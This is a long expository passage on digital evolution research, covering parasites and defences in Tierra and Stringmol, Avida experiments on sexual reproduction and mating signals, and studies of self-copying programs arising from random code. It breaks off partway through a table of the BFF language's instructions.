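The programs share a block of memory called the soup, which held about 60,000 instructions in most of the early runs. A program can write only to its own block of the soup and one more that it requests for its offspring, but it can read and run other programs' code. Each program has its own virtual processor, and the system runs the processors in turn, each for a short time.

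The ancestor has 80 instructions, 48 of which belong to templates. Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, lists its code line by line. It copies itself in four stages:

1. It searches backwards for the template 1111, which marks its beginning, and forwards for 1110, which marks its end. Subtracting one address from the other gives its length.
2. It requests a free block of that length.
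3. It calls its copying code, which begins with the template 1100. This is a loop that copies one instruction, reduces a counter by one, moves on to the next instruction and repeats until the counter reaches zero.
4. It divides, which gives the copy its own processor and ends the parent's right to write there. It then returns to the second stage.

The hand-written program executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 to make each later one. Its code is both the program that runs and the data that is copied, much like the tape in von Neumann's machine. After the programs have executed about 400,000 instructions in total, about 375 of them fill most of the soup.

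### Errors, deaths and the lack of a score

Ray programmed Tierra to make errors. One bit flips for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly 3 to 8 percent of the ancestor's offspring contain a copying error. Bits also flip at random places in the soup, about once every 10,000 steps, so no program can last forever. Finally, instructions occasionally give a slightly wrong result, such as adding two instead of one.

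When the soup is about 80 percent full, a part of the system called the reaper begins to remove programs. New programs join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper removes the one at the top. Errors move a program up the queue, and success with two of the harder instructions moves it down. In general, the older a program is, the more likely it is to die. A program that dies loses its processor and its claim on memory, but its code stays in the soup until another program writes over it.

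Memory and processor time were scarce, and programs that made more copies before they died left more descendants, so selection favoured fast and reliable copying even though the programs had no assigned task or score. Ray's rules still affected which programs had the advantage. Short programs do better when every program gets the same amount of processor time, because they have less to copy, but they lose this advantage when the time is proportional to length.

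*Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) counts Tierra among the systems that impose an explicit fitness function to keep the population copying. This description fits the reaper's queue, which penalises errors directly, but it fits the rest of Tierra less well, where a program's success came to depend on the other programs around it.

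### Shorter programs and the first parasites

Flipping a bit changes an instruction but not a program's length. Lengths changed because some mutants mismeasured their own length and copied too much or too little. Where short programs had the advantage, the ancestor's descendants shrank from 80 instructions to between 22 and 30, in as little as 300 million steps. The shortest needed 146 steps for its first copy, while the ancestor needed 5.75 times as many.

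Programs shrank fastest when copying errors affected about one in four of them per generation. When errors affected half or more, the population often died out, presumably because too few offspring could still copy themselves.

A parasite arose from an error in how a program measured its own length. A single flipped bit can change 1100, the template that marks the ancestor's copying code, into 1110, the template that marks the end of the program. The mutant then finds the end template in the middle of its code, calculates its length as 45 instructions and copies only those. Its offspring has no copying loop, so it cannot reproduce alone.

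A 45-instruction parasite can copy itself if an ancestor is nearby. It measures itself, requests a block of memory the same length and calls the copying code marked by the template 1100. Its own code does not contain this template, so the search continues into neighbouring programs, usually as far as 200 to 400 instructions away. If the search reaches an ancestor's copying code, the parasite's processor runs that code. The processor still holds the parasite's location and length, so the ancestor's loop copies the parasite. The processor then returns to the parasite's own code, which divides off the new copy.

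The host loses nothing directly, since the parasite uses its own processor time. But the parasite has a little over half as much code to copy, so it multiplies faster. Once hosts become rare, most parasites have no copying code within reach. Their calls produce errors, the reaper removes them, and the hosts recover until the parasites multiply again.

Parasites also seem to have preserved variety. In one experiment without mutation, Ray put self-copying programs of 20 sizes in a soup, and after 30 million steps only eight sizes remained. When he added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite. Ecologists know of similar cases in which a predator stops the strongest competitor from taking over.

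### Resistance, theft and unrolled loops

Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out. The same parasite could coexist with the ancestor indefinitely. Resistant programs dominated some soups for long periods, but 51-instruction parasites occasionally overcame this resistance. Ray tested 15 versions of these parasites against a resistant host, and only one could persist.

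Other programs, called "hyper-parasites", used the parasites' processors to copy themselves. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code sends the parasite's processor to the hyper-parasite's own instructions instead of back to the parasite. These instructions replace the parasite's location and length with those of the hyper-parasite, so the processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. In Ray's runs, this drove the parasites extinct.

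The soup then consisted mostly of close relatives, and programs of 61 instructions appeared that could reproduce only in groups. Each depended on a template at the end of the program before it in memory. Programs of 27 instructions later invaded the groups by sitting between two members and capturing the processor as it passed from one to the other. The whole sequence took about a billion steps.

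A longer run of 15 billion steps produced a trick that programmers call loop unrolling. The ancestor's loop does some work besides copying, such as testing the counter and jumping back to the start. One evolved program repeated the copying instructions three times in its loop, so it did this extra work once for every three instructions copied. It used 6 steps per instruction copied, compared with the ancestor's 10. The program was 36 instructions long but requested a block of 72. In that run, processor time was proportional to the size of the block, so the request doubled the program's share of that time.

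Ray wrote none of these strategies into the ancestor, but he supplied the conditions for them, especially by letting searches cross program boundaries and letting programs run their neighbours' code.

### Recombination that nobody designed

Once a soup had become complex enough, it kept producing new genomes even without flipped bits or faulty instructions. Ray attributed this to parasites, which copied sloppily and moved pieces of code from one program to another. To stop evolution and study the ecology when parasites were present, he had to both turn off mutation and require that offspring be identical to their parents.

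In *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* (1995), Ray had still not worked out the mechanism of what he called "ad hoc sexuality". He thought parasites probably could not distinguish the code of living programs from dead code or unfinished offspring. Tierra's rules suggest two ways an offspring could end up with pieces of two programs. First, a program whose end template has mutated may find a neighbour's end template instead and copy everything up to it. Second, copying may stop early, for example because another program's code has redirected the processor. The rest of the offspring's block then keeps its old contents, so the offspring begins with its parent's instructions and ends with those of a dead program.

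The second case resembles a bacterium that takes up DNA from a dead cell, and it probably shares the drawback that the dead are more likely than the living to carry faulty genes. Errors move a program towards the top of the reaper's queue, so faulty programs are likely to supply more than their share of the dead code.

Ray's team also added recombination deliberately. Ray (1998), in *Tierra.doc 17-3-98 documentation for the Tierra Simulator*, credits the programmer Dan Pirone with a crossover feature that swaps segments of code between programs. The system performs the swap whether or not the programs contain code for it. Ray (1995), in *Implementation of Digital Sex*, objected to this because he wanted recombination to be optional and under the organism's control, so that selection could favour or remove it.

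He proposed instead giving a program two genomes, interleaved in alternating memory positions. The processor would run one genome, and the program could switch between the two while copying, so its offspring would get a mixture. Programs with one genome could share the same soup and compete with those that had two. By 1995 he had built only part of this design.

Recombination arose in Tierra without anyone designing it, but there is no good evidence that selection favoured it. Parasites spread because they had less to copy, and they could have scrambled genomes as a side effect. Testing whether recombination helped would require comparing soups with and without it, as biologists did with sexual and asexual yeast. Ray did not report such a comparison.

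The most suggestive case of mixing between programs is the 51-instruction parasite that overcame resistance. It descended directly from the 45-instruction parasite, with one instruction replaced by seven of unknown origin. A flipped bit cannot insert seven instructions, so they may have come from another program. Even if they did, one successful insertion is little evidence of the average effect of mixing, since nobody counted the genomes that mixing ruined. Researchers later studied the evolution of sex more directly in Avida, a related system.

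### Stringmol, where parasites made copying more complicated

In Stringmol, a program is a string of symbols that copies other strings, as an RNA-copying ribozyme copies other RNA molecules. Hickinbotham and colleagues used it to study how copiers evolve alongside parasites, which are strings that get copied but don't copy others. A parasite needs little more than a sequence that binds to a copier, so it can be short and quick to copy.

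The language has 33 symbols. Seven of them perform operations such as copying, looping and cutting, while the 26 letters mainly affect which strings bind to each other. When two strings bind, the code of one starts to run. In the hand-written seed, this code copies the partner one symbol at a time, adding the copy to the partner's end, and then cuts the copy off. Copying occasionally introduces an error, and strings decay at random. As in Tierra, no task or score determines which strings survive.

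In earlier versions of Stringmol, any string could meet any other, and parasites could drive the whole population extinct. The 2021 experiments placed the strings on a grid of 12,500 cells, where each string could bind only to its immediate neighbours. Every run began with 100 copies of a 65-symbol seed. Parasites appeared almost immediately, and 12 of the 20 runs still ended in extinction. The other eight lasted the full two million time steps. In those runs, copiers spread into empty space in waves and parasites followed close behind, much as in spatial models of early RNA.

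Strings in the surviving populations became shorter at first in seven of the eight runs, but copying took little or no less time. Later, in most runs, both the strings and the copying times became longer. Three defences against parasites, which evolved in all eight runs, help to explain why copying did not keep getting faster, as might have been expected.

One was a change in binding that made parasites stick to each other, which left them less time to exploit copiers. Another was "self-scanning", in which a string rewrites its own code before it copies its partner. This reduces the advantage of being short, though it seems wasteful. Suppose a copier takes 100 time steps to copy and a parasite takes 50. If self-scanning adds 50 steps to both, the parasite's advantage falls from twofold to 1.5-fold.

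As a third defence, copiers checked their partners. The copier passes control to its partner and begins copying only if the partner has the code to pass control back. In the run the researchers examined most closely, a copier with this check took 262 time steps to copy an identical string. A parasite that had exploited earlier copiers spent 218 steps bound to the new one without being copied. By 1.5 million time steps, copiers in this run had added two more checks, and only 323 of 5,671 reactions were parasitic.

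New parasites in Stringmol nearly always came from copiers that had lost part of their copying code, not from older parasites, so they could inherit the code that passed the checks. In Tierra, the parasite that overcame resistance descended from another parasite. When parasites became rare in Stringmol, selection no longer maintained the elaborate checks, so simpler copiers spread and the parasites returned. This pattern supports the view that parasites drove the complexity, although the researchers had no parasite-free runs for comparison.

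Stringmol also provides a traced example of accidental recombination, which Tierra lacked. The first self-scanning string in the closely studied run began with a mutation that changed where a copy was written, which left three of the seed's four sections attached to another copier. Misplaced cuts then shortened the product, and a later reaction joined the shortened string to the front of a longer one. A final misplaced cut released a string that could copy itself and others like it. Single copying errors set off large rearrangements that would have been very unlikely to arise one symbol at a time.

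Recombination happened to produce the defence that spread, but this does not show that selection favoured recombination itself. Mutation rates rose in a similar way. A self-scanning string can make errors when it rewrites its own code, so self-scanning roughly doubled the rate of copying errors, and the higher rate spread along with the defence.

### Why novelty slowed in Tierra

In 1991 Ray described Tierra's evolution as open-ended, but in 1995 he reported less encouraging results from 28 runs with four slightly different machine languages. Programs shrank on average to between 34 and 60 percent of the ancestor's length, depending on the language, and then levelled off, usually within about 1,000 generations. In the language he studied most closely, longer runs produced no significant further evolution. Parasites had usually died out by the middle of a run. Ray found that they disappeared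 as programs became more compact, perhaps because very short programs have little code that a parasite can do without.

Ray's main explanation was that a program of 20 to 60 instructions already did everything Tierra rewarded. A more complex program would take longer to copy and gain nothing. Spiegelman's test-tube RNA had shrunk for much the same reason.

Some populations may also have stopped improving before they reached the fastest solution. In the fourth language, eight runs that differed only in their random numbers ended with programs of 23 to 43 instructions. Ray suggested that the longer programs were not failures, because most of them had unrolled their loops and used fewer steps per instruction copied. But they also had more instructions to copy, and at least some of them seem to have been slower overall. The 43-instruction program needed 143 steps for a complete copy, while one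 with 24 instructions needed 95.

Programs grew longer under some conditions. When processor time was proportional to program length, Ray saw populations stay near the ancestor's size for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps. They then jumped to lengths of 400 to 800 instructions within one or two million steps. When the rules favoured long programs, one run produced genomes of more than 23,000 instructions, though a longer genome does not necessarily do anything new.

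As a remedy, Ray proposed a more demanding environment. In 1995 he was still planning a version of Tierra that would run on many networked computers, using whatever processor time their owners left idle. Programs would benefit from detecting which computers had idle time and moving to them, for instance by following the night around the world. He hoped that this would reward complex behaviour and that competition among the resulting programs would make them more complex still.

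Stringmol suggests that a complicated physical environment may not be necessary, since its grid was uniform and parasites alone made complex copying worthwhile. But this complexity lasted only while the parasites did, and all of it served to control copying. Ray also considered inserting useful code into programs and giving them processor time according to how well that code worked. This would reward abilities other than copying, but people would have to choose which ones.

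## When digital organisms evolve sexual reproduction in Avida

Avida rewards programs with processor time for work other than copying. Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created it at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, and according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* it has become the most widely used digital system for studying evolution. Like Tierra, it starts from a hand-written ancestor that copies itself. Researchers have used Avida, but not Tierra, to run controlled comparisons between populations that recombine and populations that do not, and experiments in which organisms can evolve from one way of reproducing to the other.

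### How an Avida organism earns processor time

An Avida organism is a program with its own virtual processor, and it occupies one cell of a grid. Its genome is a circular list of instructions drawn from a set of about 26, including ones for arithmetic, jumps, input, output and copying. To reproduce, the organism runs a loop that copies its genome into new memory one instruction at a time. Each time it copies an instruction, there is a small chance that it writes a random one instead. A divide instruction then splits off the copy, and Avida puts the offspring in a random cell, killing any organism already there. Because organisms are killed at random, those that copy themselves quickly are more likely to leave offspring before they die.

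Avida gives each organism a basic allowance of processor time in proportion to its genome length, to offset the advantage that short programs often had in Tierra. Organisms can earn more time by performing logic operations. An organism reads one or two random numbers, each a string of 32 bits, and outputs another. If all 32 bits of the output are correct for a rewarded operation, the organism runs faster. For OR, for example, the output must have a 1 wherever at least one input has a 1, and a 0 everywhere else. An organism can earn each reward only once in its life.

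The ancestor cannot perform any of these operations. Even AND takes at least nine instructions in the right order, according to *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, and no single instruction earns a reward by itself. In most of the experiments described here, nine operations had values from 1 to 5, with higher values for harder operations. Performing an operation with value *v* multiplied an organism's speed by 2ᵛ. An organism that performed all nine would run 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as fast as one that performed none.

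An organism's expected fitness is its speed divided by the time it takes to produce an offspring. Ortega, Wulff and Fortuna (2023) explain in *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* that selection therefore favours both faster copying and the ability to perform logic operations. People decide which operations to reward, but they don't choose which organisms reproduce.

### Two instructions for dividing

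Avida organisms reproduce asexually by default. Misevic's doctoral dissertation, *Digital Sex* (2006), compared this with a new, sexual way of reproducing. Ofria and the biologist Richard Lenski supervised the dissertation, and the three also published its work on Muller's ratchet and genome structure as joint papers.

The two ways of reproducing differ in a single instruction. *Divide-asex* places the offspring straight onto the grid, while *divide-sex* holds it in a birth chamber until another organism's offspring arrives. Avida then picks two random points, swaps the code between them with the matching stretch of the other genome, and places both offspring in random cells. If the points are at positions 20 and 45, each offspring has the other parent's code between those positions and its own parent's code everywhere else.

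Avida matches the stretches by their position in the genome, so relatives usually exchange code that has the same function. If the genomes differ in length, Avida scales the positions. Organisms cannot select their partners.

### Small populations and Muller's ratchet

Misevic first tested whether sex protects small populations against Muller's ratchet. Entirely sexual and entirely asexual populations of up to 3,600 organisms initially evolved at five mutation rates. Misevic then picked one sexual and one asexual founder for each mutation rate from the best-adapted organisms. Each founder started 100 new populations at each of six maximum sizes, from 4 to 128 organisms. These 6,000 populations ran for roughly 50,000 generations or until they died out. Populations could die out because Avida removes organisms that take too long to reproduce.

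There were 30 combinations of mutation rate and population size. In 13 of them every population survived, and in four none did. In the other 13, more sexual than asexual populations survived, and the difference was statistically significant in four:

| New mutations per genome | Maximum population | Asexual survivors (of 100) | Sexual survivors (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 41 |
| 1 | 8 | 60 | 87 |
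| 3 | 16 | 67 | 95 |
| 10 | 32 | 18 | 70 |

These large differences occur in a narrow range. At three mutations per genome, reducing the maximum population from 16 to 8 left no asexual survivors and three sexual ones. Raising it to 32 left 97 asexual survivors and 99 sexual ones.

The surviving sexual populations were often less fit than the asexual ones. At 0.3 mutations per genome, asexual survivors had significantly higher average fitness in populations of 16 and 64. To find out why, Misevic tested all 2,500 possible single mutations in both the asexual and sexual founders used at that mutation rate. In the asexual founder, 42 percent were lethal, compared with 24 percent in the sexual one. A tiny population with many possible lethal mutations is more likely to die out, but it may be fitter if it survives, because lethal mutations cannot accumulate.

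This difference between the founders also weakens the evidence that sex helped populations survive. The 100 populations behind each number in the table all descend from one organism, so the differences between sexual and asexual populations may partly reflect their founders' genomes. Sexual populations did better for all five pairs of founders, but all five pairs would favor the same side by chance one time in 16. A cleaner test would have started sexual and asexual populations from genomes that differed only in the divide instruction.

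### How sex changes the genome

The founders raised the possibility that sex itself makes genomes more tolerant of mutations. To test this, Misevic evolved 100 sexual and 100 asexual populations for more than 10,000 generations. The sexual and asexual ancestors were both 50 instructions long and differed only in the divide instruction.

Misevic then took ten organisms from each population and replaced their instructions one at a time with a placeholder that does nothing. If an organism could no longer perform an operation, the replaced instruction had been part of the code for it. The code for each operation was more compact in sexual populations, averaging 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.70 in asexual ones. Different operations also shared fewer instructions in sexual populations, where separation between operations averaged 0.84 on the same scale, compared with 0.77.

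Biologists call a genome with compact, separate parts modular. Sex probably favours modularity because a random swap is less likely to cut through a compact block of code. If the code for an operation is spread around the genome, an offspring is more likely to inherit incompatible parts of it from its two parents.

To measure the effects of mutations, Misevic tested every single mutant of the same organisms, along with a million random mutants of each for every number of mutations from two to ten. The average fitness *W* of organisms with *m* mutations, relative to the unmutated organism, roughly followed

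log₁₀ *W*(*m*) = −α*m*^β

Here α measures the harm from one mutation, and β describes how the harm builds up. Average α was 0.55 in sexual populations and 0.77 in asexual ones. A random mutation therefore left an organism with an average of 28 percent of its fitness in a typical sexual population and 17 percent in a typical asexual one.

If mutations act independently, β is 1. Kondrashov's theory of sex requires harmful mutations to compound one another, which would make β greater than 1. β averaged 0.93 in sexual populations, where ten mutations do as much damage as 8.5 independent ones, and 0.86 in asexual populations, where ten do as much as 7.3. Harmful mutations in Avida partly cancel out on average, even after thousands of generations of sex, so Kondrashov's theory does not seem to apply there.

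Sexual populations were about 3.7 times as fit as asexual ones overall, but this advantage disappeared when Misevic left out the populations with long genomes. A faulty program sometimes copied its genome twice because it failed to detect that it had finished copying. Average genome length at least doubled in 35 sexual populations but in only nine asexual ones.

Misevic also evolved 200 more populations in which Avida prevented offspring from differing in length from their parents by more than 10 percent. The gap in compactness fell from 0.125 to 0.023, and the gap in separation was no longer statistically significant. The gap in α shrank by more than two-thirds, while the gap in β stayed about the same. Misevic emphasises that all the differences kept the same direction. But most were much smaller, which suggests that sex affected genome structure largely by making doublings more common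 or more useful.

Horizontal gene transfer may have similar effects. *Horizontal Gene Transfer Leads to Increased Task Acquisition and Genomic Modularity* (Wiser, Canino-Koning and Ofria, 2019) compared Avida populations with and without horizontal transfer in an environment that changed in cycles. The populations that had it evolved more modular genomes and performed more operations.

### Letting sexual and asexual organisms compete

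In the experiments so far, Misevic decided how each population reproduced, so the results could not show whether sex would spread by itself. Adami told Caltech that researchers would probably first observe selection for genetic exchange in digital organisms, because it is hard to keep changing the environment in a petri dish. Misevic's largest experiment tested for such selection by letting *divide-asex* mutate into *divide-sex* and back.

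The experiment used populations of up to 3,600 organisms and a set of 27 instructions, including one for each way of dividing. Each copied instruction had a 0.2 percent chance of being replaced by a random one, so about one birth in 13,500 would switch from one way of dividing to the other. In a full population, that is about one switch every four generations.

Nine logic operations always brought rewards, as before. Misevic added 68 others, of which 25 brought a reward and 43 a penalty at any given time. At regular intervals, Avida picked one rewarded and one penalised operation at random and swapped their roles. Code that had evolved to perform a rewarded operation could therefore start to slow the organism down.

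Misevic tried changing the environment every 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 updates. An update is the time in which each organism executes 30 instructions on average. A generation usually took 5 to 10 updates, so the rate of change ranged from several times per generation to once every 30 to 60 generations.

The experiment also used four reward settings. In three, a penalised operation halved an organism's speed, while a rewarded one multiplied it by 2, 8 or 32, depending on the setting. In the fourth, a reward doubled speed and a penalty cut it to an eighth. Each of the 24 combinations had 20 populations that began as sexual and 20 that began as asexual, all taken from the earlier experiment on genome structure. All 960 evolved for another 100,000 updates.

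At any moment, most populations were almost entirely sexual or almost entirely asexual. Switching usually took at most a few dozen generations, and some populations switched back and forth several times.

Sex did best when the environment changed quickly and the rewards were much larger than the penalties. With 32-fold rewards and a change every 10 updates, more than 65 percent of populations were mostly sexual at the end. In general, with 8-fold and 32-fold rewards, sexual and asexual reproduction did about equally well in fast-changing environments, and asexual did better in slow-changing ones. When rewards were no larger than penalties, asexual reproduction dominated at every rate of change.

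### Why speed and rewards mattered

The effect of speed fits Fisher and Muller's account of competing mutations, because frequent changes make many different mutations useful at the same time. One organism may gain a newly rewarded operation while another loses a penalised one, and recombination can bring both changes together in one offspring.

In a slowly changing environment, a mutant that reproduces 32 times as fast as its rivals can take over a population of 3,600 within a few generations. If the next change is 30 generations away, recombination has few new improvements to bring together but still breaks up working combinations.

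The effect of the rewards needs a further explanation. Each changing operation brings a reward 25/68 of the time, or about 37 percent, and a penalty the rest of the time. Suppose a lineage keeps the ability to perform such an operation through all the changes. Its average effect on speed (the geometric mean) is as follows:

| Reward | Penalty | Average effect of keeping the operation | How sex did |
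|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | ÷ 8 | × 0.35 | Asexual reproduction dominated |
| × 2 | ÷ 2 | × 0.83 | Asexual reproduction dominated |
| × 8 | ÷ 2 | × 1.39 | Sex held its own in fast-changing environments |
| × 32 | ÷ 2 | × 2.31 | Sex held its own in fast-changing environments |

In the first two settings, keeping a changing operation does a lineage more harm than good in the long run. When changes come too quickly for the lineage to gain and lose operations in time, it does best to ignore all 68 changing operations and rely on the nine that are always rewarded. Its environment is then almost constant, so recombination has few new improvements to combine.

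The same calculation fits a follow-up experiment. Misevic kept the 32-fold rewards but allowed only 10 of the 68 changing operations to be rewarded at any time, which lowers the average effect to ×0.92. Asexual reproduction then dominated at every rate of change, although sex was most common at intermediate rates. Misevic concluded that an environment can change too much for sex to help, because each operation now took longer to become rewarding again. But there were also fewer rewards to combine, and keeping an operation was no longer beneficial on average. Either could also explain the result, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

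### How strong the case for sex is

The 65 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds. If sexual and asexual reproduction were equally good, about half the populations would be sexual at the end. More than 65 percent of 40 populations means at least 27, which would occur by chance about one time in 50. The result was also an example from 24 combinations, so one such result by chance would not be surprising.

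The evidence that the environment affected the success of sex is much better. The rate of change and the reward setting both had highly significant effects on how long populations were sexual. The reward setting accounted for about 17 percent of the variation, the rate of change for 4 percent and the interaction between them for 6 percent. The remaining 73 percent was variation among populations in the same conditions.

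Much of that variation may come from chance. If a mutation with a 32-fold reward arises in an asexual organism, the organism's descendants can take over the population and bring *divide-asex* with them, even if sex would have been more useful later. The same can happen with *divide-sex*, although recombination can separate the instruction from the useful mutation.

Misevic checked whether ancestry explained the outcome, using 600 populations with 32-fold rewards. Populations that began as sexual spent more time sexual, but in the second half of the experiment the difference was less than 10 percent. Formulas that predicted the outcome from the ancestors' fitness, genome length, modularity and response to mutations classified only 54 percent of populations correctly, and none was statistically significant. The modularity that sex produces therefore did not noticeably help sex persist.

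In fast-changing environments, populations were fitter on average while they were sexual, and in slow-changing ones they were slightly fitter while asexual. This pattern fell just short of statistical significance (*P* = 0.08). Overall, the results show that rapid change and large rewards can remove the advantage of asexual reproduction, but they are weaker evidence that these conditions favor sexual reproduction.

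*The Evolution of Sex Is Favoured During Adaptation to New Environments* (Becks and Agrawal, 2012) reports a similar result in rotifers, microscopic water animals that can reproduce with or without sex. Populations evolved higher rates of sex while they adapted to new environments, because sex quickly produced well-adapted combinations of genes.

### What the designers supplied and what they left out

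Misevic's populations evolved to use sexual reproduction, but the process of recombination did not evolve because it was built into Avida. The software stored the newborn genomes, paired them, aligned them and swapped genetic material between them. An organism needed only one mutation to use this process, and no mutation could improve the swap or break it. In living cells, genes encode the proteins that exchange DNA, so the process can change gradually or fail.

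In Tierra, code mixed by accident, and nobody showed that selection favoured the mixing. Misevic's organisms could adopt or abandon recombination, as Ray had wanted, but could not control how it worked.

Sex also had no twofold cost in these experiments, because two parents sent two offspring to the birth chamber and Avida returned two to the grid. Misevic notes that placing only one of them would have introduced this cost, but argues that the earliest forms of sex in nature probably did not have it either. The experiments are therefore more relevant to how sex might begin than to how it survives in species with males.

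Organisms did not have to spend time or energy finding a partner. They had to wait for another offspring to arrive in the birth chamber, but in pilot experiments this delay did not appreciably affect how fast populations adapted. Even the first sexual mutant in an asexual population could reproduce, because its second offspring could pair with its first. The two would be nearly identical, so swapping code between them would do little harm. The main remaining disadvantage was that recombination could break up good combinations of code.

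### Males, females and mating signals

Later versions of Avida can include some of the missing disadvantages of sex. Avida's *Using mating types (separate sexes)* (2014) explains how researchers can add males and females and require females to spend extra processor time on dividing, and even more if they choose their mates. Two studies used such features to examine how mating behaviour evolves. All their organisms reproduced sexually, so neither study tested whether sex could persist in competition with asexual organisms.

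*Runaway Sexual Selection Leads to Good Genes* (Chandler, Ofria and Dworkin, 2012) examines why females might prefer males with showy displays. In one theory, preferences and displays reinforce each other because females that choose showy males have showy sons, which attract the next generation of choosy females. In another, displays signal a male's general health.

In this version of Avida, a male's display was a number, which he could raise by running a particular instruction. Females could evolve a preference for higher numbers. Populations evolved for at least 8,000 generations with displays, preferences or both. Displays grew larger and choosy females became more common when both could evolve, as expected if each reinforces the other. Choosy females became less common over time when choosing used up some of their processor time.

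At the start, a male's display was unrelated to the rest of his performance. In populations that had both displays and preferences, males with larger displays evolved to be, along with their offspring, generally better at surviving and earning processor time. This happened even when a different instruction let males produce large displays using almost no resources. The displays became reliable because many of the same mutations affected both the display and the rest of the male's performance, whereas biologists have often assumed that displays are reliable only if weak males cannot spare the resources to produce them.

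In *Context matters*, Weigel, Testa and colleagues (2015) studied how populations lose mating signals. One new instruction broadcast a signal to nearby organisms, and another let an organism choose the signaller with the most processor time. The ancestors had both instructions and came from a population in which organisms had to signal to mate. In some of the new populations, organisms still had to signal, while in others an organism that received no signal mated with a random partner. The researchers also varied the strength of the preference, the population size and the distance between the two instructions in the genome. They ran 50 populations for each combination for about 700 generations.

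The strength of the preference had the largest effect. Where mating required a signal, populations lost signalling completely only when there was no preference, and even a modest preference preserved it. The distance between the two instructions also had an effect in these populations, but population size did not. Where signalling was optional, the distance made no significant difference.

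## Self-copying programs that arise from random code

Tierra and Avida both start from a self-copying program that a person wrote, so neither shows whether one could arise without an author. To find out, researchers have filled computer memories with random instructions and run them. Self-copying programs appeared in most of these systems, but researchers disagree about how much of this was luck and how much came from programs rewriting one another. Two papers from the same group at Google (2024 and 2026) reach different conclusions.

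### Coreworld and Amoeba

Coreworld, one of the earliest attempts, grew out of Core War, a game in which players write programs to crash each other's programs in a shared memory. In *Core-Evolution* (1989), Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues filled a ring of 3,584 memory cells with random instructions of ten kinds instead of players' programs. They started execution at random places and made the copying instruction occasionally write a random instruction.

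On its own, the random memory mostly settled into short loops. When the researchers added a hand-written program of eight instructions that copied itself, its descendants soon mutated and lost this ability, but some became loops that copied one instruction over and over. In some runs, the memory then filled with a mixture of MOV instructions, which copy another instruction, and SPL instructions, which start a second thread of execution. Each MOV usually copied a MOV or an SPL, and the SPLs kept both kinds running, so damage in one place did little harm.

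Rasmussen and colleagues point out that this mixture did not make true copies of itself. As it spread, it kept its ingredients but not their order, which leaves little for offspring to inherit. It also needed a hand-written program to start, although the researchers believed that an uneven mixture of random instructions would also have worked.

Andrew Pargellis of Bell Laboratories started from random code alone. A SIGNAL Magazine article, which Harper (1996) reposted in *Re: Modelling of abiogenesis*, puts the chance that one of his random programs could copy itself at one in 10,000. Each run began with 40 random programs, and the system added 40 more at intervals if none could reproduce. At those odds, a replicator would take about 250 batches to appear on average. A replicator could be as short as five instructions because Pargellis's language had only 16, including single instructions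 for allocating memory, copying code and starting the offspring. Parasites of two or three instructions also appeared.

Pargellis's Amoeba system later made it harder for self-copying programs to arise. According to *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000), it had 32 instructions, and a random program was expected to need nine essential ones to copy itself. But colonies arose in which programs had only seven, because neighbours shared instruction pointers, the markers that show which instruction runs next. If each essential instruction had to be one particular choice out of 32, needing two fewer would make a replicator about 1,000 times as likely.

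In a later version of Amoeba, replicators seemed to emerge in stages. Greenbaum and Pargellis (2017), in *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World*, report that some instructions first became more common than others. Short pieces of code then spread through the memory, and some combined into replicators. If this is typical, replicators do not arise purely by chance when programs overwrite one another. Checking this requires knowing how often chance alone would produce a replicator.

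### How often a random program can copy itself

Avida is well suited to measuring how often random programs can copy themselves, because researchers can run each program by itself. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) tested every possible Avida program of eight instructions. Each instruction can be any of 26, so there are 26⁸ such programs, or about 209 billion. Of these, 914 could copy themselves, about one in 230 million. None of the roughly 8 billion programs of seven instructions could.

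In *From Entropy to Information*, Adami and LaBar (2015) generated a billion random programs of 15 instructions and found 58 replicators, or one in 17 million. The odds were similar for programs of 30 instructions (one in 9 million) and 100 instructions (one in 18 million). The usual hand-written ancestor also has 15 instructions, but if every instruction had to be exactly right, 1,000 processors that each tested a million programs a second would need about 50,000 years to find it.

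Length is a poor guide because most of the instructions in a long replicator can be almost anything. Adami and LaBar therefore measure the information a replicator needs. If a fraction *f* of random programs are replicators and the language has *D* instructions, the information is

*I* = −log_*D*(*f*)

This comes to 5.1 instructions for programs of length 15. A random program of that length is as likely to copy itself as to have the right instruction in each of about five specified positions.

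The odds also depend on how often each instruction occurs. Adami and LaBar counted the instructions in their 58 replicators and drew another billion random programs with those frequencies instead of equal ones. They found 14,495 replicators, 250 times as many. The increase came only from the changed frequencies, because no program had copied, altered or competed with another.

The first replicator to appear can affect what evolves later. The 914 shortest replicators fall into two types that copy themselves in different ways, and every chain of single mutations from one type to the other passes through programs that cannot replicate. When C G and colleagues let each replicator evolve separately, only descendants of one type evolved the ability to perform logic operations. When all 914 competed in the same population, one of the same three replicators produced the eventual winner in about 65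 percent of 200 runs. The starting point therefore matters most if replicators are so rare that the first one has no competitors.

All 914 self-copying programs include the three instructions that allocate memory, copy code and divide off the offspring. Avida's designers supplied these instructions and also protected programs from one another. In a soup without that protection, a random program that cannot copy itself may still alter its neighbours and be altered by them.

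### How BFF works

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, built such a soup and called it BFF. Its language is based on Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. The soup usually holds 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, and every byte starts as a random number from 0 to 255.

In each round, or epoch, the system pairs up the programs at random and joins each pair into a tape of 128 bytes. It runs the tape from the first byte for at most 8,192 steps, then cuts it in half and returns both halves to the soup. Because the instructions and the data are on the same tape, a program can rewrite itself, its partner or both.

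Two movable markers, the read head and the write head, determine which bytes an instruction affects. Only ten of the 256 byte values are instructions:

| Symbol | Effect |
|---|---|
| `<` and `>` | Move the read head one byte left or right |
| `{` and `}` | Move the write head one byte left or right |
| `-` and `+` | Lower or raise the byte at the read head by one |
| `.` | Copy the byte at the read head to the write head |
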